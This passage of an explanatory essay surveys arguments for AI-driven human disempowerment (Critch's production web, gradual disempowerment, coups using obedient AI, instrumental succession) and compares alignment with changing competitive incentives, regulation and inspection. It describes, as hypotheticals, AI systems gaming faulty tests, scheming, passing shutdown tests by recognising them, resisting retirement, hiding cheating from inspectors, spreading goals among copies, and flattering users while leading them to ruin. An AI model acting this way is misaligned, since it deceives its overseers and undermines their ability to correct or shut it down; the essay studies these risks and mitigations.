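The machines in the story do have goals of a sort. Critch loosely describes each firm's objective as maximising production, although its real objective is whatever training put into its software. A machine that wanted to produce more might also seek power, but most of the story could happen as long as it kept producing. The hardest part to explain without power-seeking is why nobody can shut the firms down. In the third version, governments could shut them down only by fighting a civil war against the firms and the people who depend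 on them. Those people could put up much of the resistance even if no machine wanted power.

A faster version, in which automated organisations take over much of the economy within a year, does involve power-seeking. The organisations give homeowners cars and yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation, and send armed drones to heads of state to encourage them to accept a disarmament deal. Because these organisations are trying to control people, this version loses some of its important steps under the test.

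Critch also describes a war that easily passes the test. Two countries each threaten to annihilate the other if their AI monitoring systems detect an attack, and one system malfunctions and falsely reports one. The result is the same whether a machine retaliates automatically or officers follow standing orders. The story doesn't need selection either, because the danger comes from two governments that each intend to deter the other.

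### Why the owners would lose out

In the discussion under the post, Christiano asked why the firms' shareholders do so badly. A firm whose AI systems served its shareholders could automate everything, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as any of them. It could then give the proceeds to its shareholders, who would presumably want food and air. Competition may force firms to produce a great deal, but it doesn't determine who benefits.

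Critch answered with the example of an automated chief executive that at first holds regular meetings with its board. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the chief executive to consult them less. It warns them that its decisions will then match their wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead. Every board does this, though each wishes the others would stop.

Christiano replied that a machine which keeps its directors happy from day to day while leading them to their deaths is a central example of misalignment. Critch saw it as a machine that follows its instructions well in a bad competitive environment. They disagree partly about what "aligned" means, but Christiano's objection is still strong. A chief executive that understood where the company was heading, and cared about what the directors wanted, would surely tell them about more than a slight loss of accuracy.

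Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how much firms gain by neglecting people. Suppose the average owner reinvests 99 per cent of income, while one owner reinvests 95 per cent and spends the rest on living well. Christiano estimated that this owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If everyone earns the same return, it would fall by only about a third. Critch expected the advantage to be larger early on, when a country that automated faster could threaten its neighbours. Neither had measurements. Critch put the chance of human extinction this century through such a race between cultures at 10 per cent or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at no more than about 3 per cent.

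According to a later review on the same page, the post is one of the most important on AI risk, but its stories wrongly assume that firms always make the most efficient change. Large firms can stay inefficient for a long time when competition is weak, and their customers may rebel. This would slow the process, but would reverse it only if customers kept rewarding firms that left people in charge.

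### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a broader argument of this kind in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They think people could lose their influence through many ordinary cases of AI replacing people, without any takeover attempt. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought. AI could weaken both kinds of influence.

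Employers now have to offer wages and conditions that people will accept. If AI does the same work better for less money, people lose their wages and their part in deciding what the economy produces. Each replacement can be sensible. For example, a hospital that buys better scheduling software may treat more patients, and its managers aren't deciding whether people in general should keep their jobs.

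Culture has also depended on living people. A movement that taught its followers to stop eating would soon die out with them, so selection has kept the most destructive ideas rare. But AI systems can also write songs, news and sermons, so an idea that harmed people could spread without harming the systems that spread it.

States depend on people for taxes, among other things. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike would soon bankrupt it. If AI companies came to pay 95% of its revenue, the government could ignore the same strike. It would also need fewer clerks and soldiers who might refuse an order. Politicians might still sign the laws, but rely on AI systems to recommend, write and interpret them. The government's incentive to listen to citizens can weaken even if no official wants them to be powerless.

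Changes in one area can speed up changes in the others. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying for laws that favour automation, and people who get most of their news from AI systems may find those laws natural. Eventually people might be unable to reverse the process. The process could even lead to human extinction, since keeping billions of people alive takes land and energy that could be used for other things.

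*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models the central loop mathematically, using a person and an AI adviser. The adviser optimises something other than the person's power, and its advice changes how much the person relies on it. Suppose good advice leads someone to hand over, each month, a tenth of the decisions they still make alone. If they started by handing over 20 per cent of their decisions, the share would reach 77 per cent after a year. The paper accepts Thorstad and Tarsney's criticism that the power-seeking theorems depend on an assumption about how goals are distributed, and its own argument does not rely on that assumption.

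Handing decisions to an AI system does not always disempower people. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use language models, it depends on what the deference leads to, such as a distorted view of reality or value judgements that aren't really the person's own. Someone who lets an AI system fill in a tax form may simply save time. The paper also predicts that people will face competition from others working with AI assistants before they face it from AI systems working alone, in which case the first people to lose influence will lose it to other people.

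Kulveit and colleagues' argument also assumes that institutions serve people reasonably well today. The forum post *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions this, because people can correct a drift only if their institutions still respond to them. It also describes a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo in which people gradually lose the ability to correct the drift. Organisations delegate more to AI because people are slow, people then lose the skills they no longer use, and resistance becomes steadily harder.

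Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback in such scenarios runs in only one direction. Each loss of influence leads to another, and nobody organises against it. But people also respond to what they expect to happen. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI is about to make people powerless could cause a political upheaval long before the belief came true. Jedlička calls this kind of upheaval a social singularity.

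This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but resistance can fail. In the third version of Critch's story, some people ask their governments to shut the firms down, but this doesn't work because too many others depend on the firms. Unrest might even speed up the decline if a frightened government replaced its police with machines. Much depends on whether people resist while the economy still needs them.

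### Whether honest AI advisers would prevent it

The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the most developed objection. It grants that people may stop earning wages, but points out that some of them would still own the companies, so the income from AI would go to people. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50 per cent. People with money would also still decide which films and news services succeed, even if AI made all of them.

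According to the post, it is especially hard to see how the most powerful people would lose control. The leaders of the main AI companies and countries may be only a few dozen people. If AI systems were aligned, these leaders could ask them where things were heading, get a truthful answer and agree to change course. The post therefore concludes that the convincing versions of the argument either rely on misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few people. Its guess is that everyone being disempowered despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

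Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment*, had already considered a world in which everyone has a loyal AI representative. Companies and states would have them too, and could pay for much better ones. Today a person suing a large company may outwit its lawyers, who also have human brains, but a cheap AI system would probably lose to an expensive one. Even if the systems were equally good, a company's thousand representatives could share all their information and follow one plan, while those of a thousand citizens would serve people with different wishes. Kulveit still thinks personal representatives would help somewhat.

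A comment quoted in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* compares an AI system that accepts correction to prosthetic legs, as opposed to a sedan chair carried by other people. The comparison works for one person's control over one machine, but it is less reassuring if a company controls a much more capable system than that person does.

Kulveit's reply explains how ordinary citizens could lose power, but not why company directors and presidents would. Those leaders would lose power only if they also failed to coordinate. Suppose two companies each earn 3 a year if both keep human approval for major decisions. If only one drops it, that company earns 5 and the other earns nothing. If both drop it, they earn 1 each. In a single year, each company does better by dropping approval, whatever the other does. But if each would drop approval for good once the other did, both do better by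 keeping it, as long as the chance of competing again the next year is more than one half.

So good advice helps most when no company can win outright in a single round. One defender of the gradual disempowerment argument imagined a contest between two teams of people and AI systems, in which only the team with more power at the end of the week survives. The team that insists on keeping people in charge loses. A critic asked why both teams couldn't survive. The assumption that only one survives matters because an eliminated team can't retaliate.

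An agreement is also more likely to fail when there are more competitors. If each company has a 95 per cent chance of keeping it for a year, the chance that all of them do is about 86 per cent with three companies but only 36 per cent with twenty. Defenders also point to climate change, where clear scientific warnings have not produced enough action. The comparison is imperfect because the leaders in these scenarios would be warned of their own loss of power, possibly within a few years.

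The other possibility is that the advisers are not fully aligned. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a world with about twenty leading AI companies, in which many customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down long-term dangers. Companies that sell blunter systems lose business. No AI system seeks power, but fewer and fewer people hear the truth about what is happening. The post calls this scenario surprisingly convincing but says it probably would not last, because millions of AI systems could be working on better alignment in the meantime.

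According to one reply to the post, the argument needs misalignment if "aligned" means that the AI system has solved the whole problem of AI safety, but not if it means that the system does what its developer wants and approves. The definition matters because the flattering assistant may do exactly what its developer wants and still fail its user.

Both Critch's argument and the gradual disempowerment argument therefore pass the test, but they depend on a failure of coordination, or on AI systems that satisfy people's immediate wishes while neglecting their longer-term interests. Both failures are familiar from politics and business, but it is much less clear that they would continue until even the most powerful people had lost control. It is easier to support the weaker conclusion that most people could lose their influence while a few kept theirs.

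### When people seize power with AI

Those few might also take power deliberately. A president who wants to close parliament by force needs soldiers to surround the building, officials to carry out the new decrees and technicians to keep the broadcasts running. Many of them may refuse. If AI systems did all these jobs and obeyed only the president, the president could attempt this with a handful of people instead of the thousands it once took.

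This argument passes the test because the goal it relies on belongs to people, and it fails if we remove their aim of gaining power. Alignment also affects this risk differently from the risk in the takeover argument. Making a machine reliably obey its operator removes the danger that it will pursue a goal of its own, but makes it more useful to an operator who is planning a coup. A machine that refused unlawful orders from anyone would be safer in this respect. The argument does not need selection, although competition could help to concentrate control of powerful AI systems among a few people.

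Honest advisers are a weaker safeguard here. One critic in the debate over gradual disempowerment expected good advice to protect people, but still thought that some leaders might deceive everyone else or deny them access to trustworthy AI systems. Honest advice might also fail to deter the president, because an adviser might accurately report that the coup would succeed.

Power could end up equally concentrated without a coup. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes wealthy owners who don't interfere with competition. Wages disappear, the owners' investments grow, and governments come to depend on the owners instead of on everybody else. According to the post, coups are more worrying because they would concentrate power further. But somebody who owns nothing might have little influence in either case, and a law against coups would not prevent power from concentrating through competition.

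### Instrumental succession

Companies and states might also supply the drive for power that earlier writers expected machines to have. In *Instrumental succession*, Estep (2026) argues that today's leading language models have no final goal of their own. They serve millions of users and contain those users' goals "as a river contains water".

An AI system's owners already do most of what instrumental convergence would lead the system to do for itself. They protect it from attack and interruption, stop rivals from copying it, improve its abilities, and obtain money, computer chips and energy for it. They do so for their own reasons, such as profit or military advantage, whether or not the system itself has these goals.

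Estep predicts that the owners will gradually hand these tasks to the AI systems. Estep compares this to a car with controls for both a human driver and a self-driving system. The system learns from the driver and takes over more and more of the driving, until the human controls no longer work. As evidence that this change has begun, Estep cites figures from the AI company Anthropic. Its Claude models wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code added to the company's software before February 2025, and more than 80 per cent by May 2026. Anthropic's engineers now mainly direct and review the work.

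The early part of this argument doesn't need AI systems with goals, since the first drive for power is human. The later part is less clear. A car that does all the steering can still go where its passenger asks, and a model that writes 80 per cent of a company's code need not choose what the company builds. The goal is still the company's if the AI system only carries out the company's plans. But if the system comes to protect itself and gather resources for its own reasons, the argument does need AI systems with goals.

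Estep suggests that AI systems could inherit these tendencies through training and everyday practice, without anyone intending it. That is possible, since training can reinforce a habit of gathering resources. But a company protecting its model is not quite the same as a model preserving itself. The company protects the model while it is useful and retires it when a better one is ready, and a model that wanted to survive would have reason to resist being retired.

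To get from a transfer of control to a catastrophe, we also need the premise that AI systems, or the people who still direct them, would use their control in ways that leave everyone else dead or permanently powerless. Estep thinks the transfer could instead bring people and AI closer together, and recommends that they deliberately merge.

The arguments differ in whose goals they need, what has to be selected and what evidence would count against them:

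| Argument | Whose goals it needs | What must be selected | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by a misaligned agent | An AI system's, including some goal that power would serve | Nothing | Highly capable systems reliably decline real chances to seize power |
| Scheming | An AI system's, reaching beyond its training | Nothing, unless selection is to explain where the schemer came from | Reliable methods show that training doesn't produce such goals |
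| Hendrycks's evolutionary argument | Nobody's aim at power at first; an AI system's if it later resists people | AI systems that spread at people's expense | Systems that are honest and easy to remove spread faster, even under strong competition |
| Critch's production web | The ordinary goals of firms and their customers | Firms that operate with less human control | Firms that keep people in control hold their share of the market, or agreements protect them |
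| Gradual disempowerment | The ordinary goals of people and institutions | Firms, customs and governments that depend less on people | People keep their influence where AI has replaced most human work |
| Seizure of power by people using AI | A human group's aim at power | Nothing | AI systems refuse to help with a seizure of power, whoever gives the order |
| Instrumental succession | Those of companies and states at first; possibly an AI system's later | Nothing, though competition speeds up delegation | AI does nearly all the work for many years, and people still set its aims and can take back control |

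## Aligning agents or changing what competition rewards

People who want to keep AI systems from gaining too much power can align the systems or change the conditions they compete under, called the selection environment. Aligning a system means giving it the goals its developers and users intend. Changing the selection environment means making power less useful for survival and copying, whatever goals a system has.

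### A smaller start or a smaller advantage

Suppose that AI systems that gain power grow by 5 per cent a round and restrained ones by 2 per cent, like the two variants in the earlier arithmetic. If the power-gaining systems start with 1 per cent of the total, they reach half of it in about 159 rounds. Better alignment might cut their starting share to 0.1 per cent, which would delay that point by about 80 rounds, to about round 238.

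The gain is small because the systems multiply. Each round raises the ratio of power-gaining systems to restrained ones by about 3 per cent, and 80 such rises make up for a tenfold cut. If *p* is the starting share, *g* the growth rate of the power-gaining systems and *r* that of the restrained ones, the number of rounds to reach half is

$$t=\frac{\ln\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)}{\ln\left(\frac{1+g}{1+r}\right)}$$

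Alignment changes *p*, which sits inside a logarithm. Fines, legal liability or customers who punish bad behaviour change *g*, and these have a larger effect:

| Measure | Starting share | Growth of power-gaining systems | Rounds to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 5% | 159 |
| Better alignment | 0.1% | 5% | 238 |
| Half the growth advantage | 1% | 3.5% | 315 |
| Both of these | 0.1% | 3.5% | 473 |
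| No growth advantage | 1% | 2% | Never |

Perfect alignment would also prevent the takeover, because there would be no power-gaining systems to grow, but it would have to stay perfect. If one in a million restrained systems became power-gaining each round, the power-gaining systems would still reach a half share in about 355 rounds.

Removing the growth advantage leaves the original 1 per cent of the systems in place, which is good enough only if they can't do much harm by themselves.

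### One planner who reads the rules

Suppose a government forbids any parcel carrier to own more than 10 per cent of the country's depots. A carrier that grew because of its founder's habit will stop growing when it reaches the limit. But a manager who wants to control the trade hears about the rule a year before it takes effect and sets up seven companies in the names of cousins, each with 9 per cent of the depots. The rule has limited the size of each carrier, as its drafters intended, but one person controls 63 per cent of the depots. A further rule about cousins would send the manager looking for another method, because the manager would still want to control the trade.

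A capable enough AI system might do serious harm without spreading first. Suppose companies deploy 100 such systems over several years, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of trying to seize power and succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent. If better alignment cuts each system's chance to 0.1 per cent, the total falls to about 10 per cent. The same tenfold improvement gained only 80 rounds under competition, but here it removes most of the danger. Equal growth rates would remove none of it, because a system could act before anyone had copied it.

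### Shaping and checking motives

The most direct way to align a system is to train it towards the motives its developers intend. One option in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, by Mallen and Shlegeris, is to finish training with high-quality examples of intended behaviour, in the hope of overwriting motives that earlier rewards produced. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* recommends several layers of defence, such as firm rules against seeking power as well as good general values. If a system notices that it wants reward for its own sake, its character should lead it to respond stably and predictably.

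Developers then have to check whether the training worked. A Google DeepMind employee quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger thezvi, says researchers can test whether an AI system behaves well but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. So researchers also try to infer a system's motives from its written reasoning or its internal computations.

Internal computations may be harder to fake than answers because, as Mallen and Shlegeris note, a system may have no deliberate control over how its thoughts look at that level. But methods of reading these computations can also fail without any deception. If developers train a system until the readings look good, its computations may shift into a form that the method misreads. Redwood Research thinks such methods may be weak, but values them because their errors differ from those of other checks. For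 example, if behavioural tests miss 20 per cent of badly motivated systems and a reading of motives independently misses 50 per cent, together they miss 10 per cent.

If selection is the main cause of the problem, efforts to align agents can succeed and still not help for long. A company might deploy an assistant with excellent motives and lose its customers to a company whose assistant breaks the law for them. Nothing was wrong with the first assistant, so checking it more carefully would not have prevented the loss.

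Motives can also change after the checks. Redwood Research describes how one copy of a system might adopt an ambitious goal, perhaps while struggling with a very large task, and pass it to other copies through shared memory. A copy with a long-term goal has much more reason to recruit others to it than a copy that cares only about the reward for its present task, so the ambitious goal may prevail. Among other defences, Redwood Research suggests repeating the checks throughout deployment and limiting how much copies can communicate through channels that people can't read.

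### Changing what training rewards

Training is a form of selection, so developers can use it to produce the motives they want. In the invented coding-agent example, the schemer earned 15 points and the agent that wanted to write correct code earned only 12, because a test was faulty and a rating favoured good-looking code. If the developers correct both flaws, the well-motivated agent also earns 15.

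Improving the reward removes the pressure against the intended motive but gives that motive no advantage over scheming. A schemer does whatever gets it deployed, so its work improves when the reward does. Mallen and Shlegeris make the same point about grading each step of a system's work instead of the final result. This can make systems less likely to care about outcomes in the world, but it doesn't make schemers less fit.

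Better rewards do more to improve a fitness-seeker's work. Redwood Research worries that such a system would put effort only into what a grader can check. If asked to study the safety of a new model, it might produce a report with handsome charts without seriously trying to find problems. Better grading late in training could redirect that effort quite quickly without changing the system's motives, because the system mainly needs to learn what now earns reward.

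When flaws in a reward are too hard to find or correct, developers can change the instructions to match what the reward favours, a technique called inoculation prompting. For example, if some tests are faulty, developers tell the model during training to pass the tests by any means. A model that games a test is then following instructions, so training doesn't teach it that disobedience is rewarded. Redwood Research suggests adding a smaller amount of training without these instructions, on tasks with reliable grading, so that good behaviour in ordinary use doesn't depend entirely on how the model generalises.

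Tests kept out of training can catch a cheating model, because behaviour that earns reward in training may fail the later test. But they still miss a scheming model that recognises them as tests.

### Controlling which systems multiply

After deployment, selection is most dangerous if AI systems multiply without anyone's approval. In an announcement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues' main recommendation is centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems. They say this control must be "absolute and complete", because anything less favours the systems that escape it.

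*Robot Evolution* made a similar proposal for physical machines in 2021. Robots could reproduce only in special centres, where people would count them, limit how many were made each day, test each new robot and, if necessary, shut the process down. Software is harder to confine because it needs no factory. Once a company has published a model, anyone with a suitable computer can copy it, and no one can recall the copies.

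Absolute control may not be necessary, though. With growth rates of 5 and 2 per cent, removing about 3 per cent of the power-gaining copies each round would stop their share from growing. The removals would have to include the copies that are hardest to find, because a variant that escaped every search would keep its full advantage and eventually replace the variants that were caught. The case for complete control is therefore strongest if such a variant is likely.

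Müller and colleagues base their case for precaution on the 1992 Rio Declaration, which concerns cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The declaration's principle easily supports keeping records of which systems can copy themselves. It gives less support to complete control of all AI reproduction, because whether such control would be cost-effective is part of the disagreement.

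Selection might also continue at another level. Genes once replicated separately and now replicate as parts of chromosomes. According to *Evolutionary Connectionism*, such changes suppress differences in fitness among the parts and can let selection act on the whole. Rainey (2023) argues in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that outside structures and cultural practices can also create heritable differences in fitness at a higher level. Suppose only companies could copy AI models. The models could no longer spread by copying themselves, but the companies would still compete, and those that gave their models more freedom might grow fastest.

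Before imposing controls, regulators need to know which systems could evolve. Rana and Singh propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that looks for five properties:

- The system can copy itself or start new instances.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- Something produces variation, such as systems that rewrite their own instructions.
- Rewards, sales, popularity or success at avoiding detection favour some versions over others.
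- The system can act on the outside world, for example through a web browser or rented computers.

A shop's chatbot that restarts every morning from the same files has few of these properties, even if it is very clever. A group of sales agents might have all five if they edit a shared set of instructions, rent servers to run more copies, and stay in service only while their sales are good. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, an existing system in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run.

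Under one proposal, developers would keep lineage records, which show where each version's prompts, memories and components came from. A company that found a dangerous behavior in one sales agent could then trace the other agents that had inherited it. Release would also depend on fixed conditions. Systems could not rent computers or deploy themselves without supervision, people would be able to revoke any version, and each system would have to pass shutdown tests planned in advance.

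These conditions are clear enough to enforce, but Rana and Singh don't say how much variation or heredity is too much, or how to combine the five properties into one judgement. A lone planner that never copies itself and keeps no memory between tasks could also look safe on most of the list and still try to seize power during a single long task. It might pass the shutdown tests as well, if it recognised them. Rana and Singh intend their assessment to supplement tests of capability and deception, which would still be necessary for cases like this.

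### Slowing the race between developers

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,224 signers when thezvi reprinted it. The signers warned that automated AI research might speed up progress until nobody could understand or control the results. Because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing progress, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

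The signers explain their own position in largely selectional terms. They say that competition pushes them into something many of them would not choose, which is also the situation of Schmookler's peaceful tribes. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training to investigate unauthorised actions by their models, but that both were also said to be working on more powerful models.

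Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the letter, and went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September. The essay called for outside evaluators inside each leading company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, summarises them, and says they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

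- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed testers would examine models and could block both their release and further training.
- Outside evaluators would have the same kind of access as employees, as bank supervisors sometimes do.
- Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
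- Models above certain levels of capability could go ahead only with matching gains in safety and security.

VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days. Suppose a company could build each model in 30 days with the help of the one before, and did no work on the next model during the wait. It would build about twelve models a year with no wait, four with a 60-day wait and three with a 90-day wait. The real effect would be smaller, because the company could keep working with its older models.

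If the law imposes the wait on every company, it becomes part of the selection environment, but if one company adopts it voluntarily, it is only a trait of that company and probably slows its growth. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the pressure to keep up with rivals. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and used the time to move staff to security work.

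Amodei thinks competition can also reward caution, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When people choose to work at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. If this is right, caution attracts talented staff and spreads by imitation, as Alchian thought profitable habits do. But this works only for practices that recruits or customers can see and value. Amodei adds that it works best for the leading company and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Anthropic's short wait suggests that the benefits of caution don't yet fully make up for its disadvantages.

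David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of such rules but makers of small custom models can't. If compliance costs $50 million a year, for example, it takes 0.1 per cent of a company's $50 billion revenue but all of the revenue of a company that earns $50 million.

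Limiting the rule to companies near the frontier answers part of this objection, since most makers of small models would be exempt, but a start-up trying to catch up with the leaders would still have to pay. Unlike the usual charge of capture, this problem doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Even if Amodei wants only safety, a rule with high fixed costs could produce selection for safety and, with it, selection of large companies. A rule whose costs rose with a company's revenue would reduce this side effect.

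Another response to the charge is to change who writes the rules. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups asked that the government, rather than AI companies, set binding standards. They also wanted independent audits and for states to remain free to pass stricter laws. This would make it harder for companies to write rules in their own favour, but wouldn't by itself make it cheaper for a small company to comply.

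If the main danger is an AI system with its own plan for power, slowing the race delays that system but doesn't change its plan. Amodei answers that researchers could use the extra time to improve alignment, because today's models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough to show how the problems arise. If the danger instead comes from people who want power, the authority to block training may attract them. A president could use it to stop a company that a rival favours while letting a friendly one continue.

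### When selection favours hiding

Any measure that removes systems for bad behaviour acts on the behaviour people notice. Suppose a developer has 1,000 versions of a model. The training reward is flawed, so half of the honest versions score too low to survive, while all the cheats do well. Inspectors then remove 95 per cent of the versions that cheat openly and 10 per cent of those that hide it:

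| | Honest | Open cheats | Hidden cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 800 | 180 | 20 |
| After training | 400 | 180 | 20 |
| After inspection | 400 | 9 | 18 |

The inspection has cut the combined share of both kinds of cheat from 20 per cent to about 6 per cent, but the share of hidden cheats has risen from 2 per cent to about 4 per cent. If the developer copies the survivors and repeats the process, hidden cheats will outnumber honest versions after the seventh cycle. With a sound reward that kept all the honest versions, the same inspections would make hidden cheats about 10 per cent rarer each cycle, relative to honest versions. Hidden cheats therefore gain on honest versions under inspection only when something else, here the unsound reward, is already removing honest versions.

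Redwood Research describes a similar process. If a developer keeps only the models that cheat in training and look well behaved under inspection, it selects for models that can balance the two, as a schemer can.

Honest tests can also have this effect if developers withdraw every system that accepts the reward for harmful behaviour. Redwood Research suggests that developers could treat the misbehaviour they find as evidence for slowing down and spending more on safety, instead of training it away and continuing at the same speed.

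Companies can respond to inspection the same way models do. If a regulator blocks training whenever a company reports a serious incident, the companies that search hardest for incidents will fall behind. Evaluators embedded in the companies would help, because they could see how hard each company was searching.

### Who can change the rules

A company can align its own systems, but it usually can't change what the market rewards. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), everyone may be safer if all labs slow down, but a lab that slows down alone risks defeat.

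A government can change the payoffs. In the earlier example, two companies each earned 3 a year if both required human approval for major decisions, and a company that dropped this requirement while the other kept it earned 5. A fine of more than 2 for dropping the requirement would make keeping it the better choice, whatever the other company did. If inspectors caught only half of the violations, the fine would have to be more than 4. Better inspection therefore allows a smaller fine, which is one reason Amodei treats embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any agreement.

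Rival companies could try to agree to slow down, but such an agreement looks a lot like a cartel. One OpenAI employee who signed the July letter expected antitrust problems, and Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. On 29 September the leading labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House. VandeHei and Allen reported that by early December there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

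People who support pacing also have to agree on what it is. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what it would mean in practice, and expects policymakers to hurriedly adopt a flawed version if nobody works out the details in advance.

Nobody can impose the fine on competing countries. According to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War*, Donald Trump has warned that tighter safety rules could give China an edge. Amodei rejects a pause partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. He wants to keep restricting exports to China while seeking agreement with it on safety. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Three 90-day waits would use up nine months if they stopped all progress.

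Alignment can be valuable even if selection is the main problem, because governments take time to agree on rules. Suppose they try to remove the growth advantage in round 200. If power-gaining systems started with 1 per cent of the total, they would have about 77 per cent by then, and their owners may be strong enough to block the rule. If better alignment had cut the starting share to 0.1 per cent, they would have about 25 per cent, and the rule could still pass.
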